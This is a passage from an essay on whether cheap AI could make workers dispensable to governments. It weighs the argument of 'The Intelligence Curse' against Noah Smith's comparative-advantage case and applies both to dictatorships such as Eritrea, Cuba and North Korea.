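All this assumes that AI can replace most workers at a low price, which many economists doubt. People may keep paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians because they prefer them. *The Intelligence Curse* answers that parents may well want a human teacher, but a government with no use for educated workers will not pay for one. That is a fair point about public schools in a dictatorship, but it is weaker where families have their own money, for instance from relatives abroad.

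The economics writer Noah Smith makes a different case, based on comparative advantage. Even if AI does everything better, computing power is limited, and its owners will use it where it earns the most. Suppose an hour of computing could either replace an hour of a clerk's work or earn $30 designing medicines. The owner should then leave the filing to a human clerk and could pay her almost $30 an hour.

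The clerk's wage depends on computing power staying scarce. If so many data centres open that an extra hour of computing earns only 30 cents, her hourly wage cannot rise much above that. Comparative advantage means she will still have something to do, but the work may not cover her rent or give a ruler any reason to care if she leaves.

Smith's argument may hold for longer in some dictatorships than in others. Eritrea, Cuba and North Korea have few advanced chips and little electricity to run them, so computing power there is likely to stay scarce for years. Their rulers will probably still need farmers, doctors and conscripts, and still try to stop them from leaving, after richer governments have stopped caring whether such people stay.
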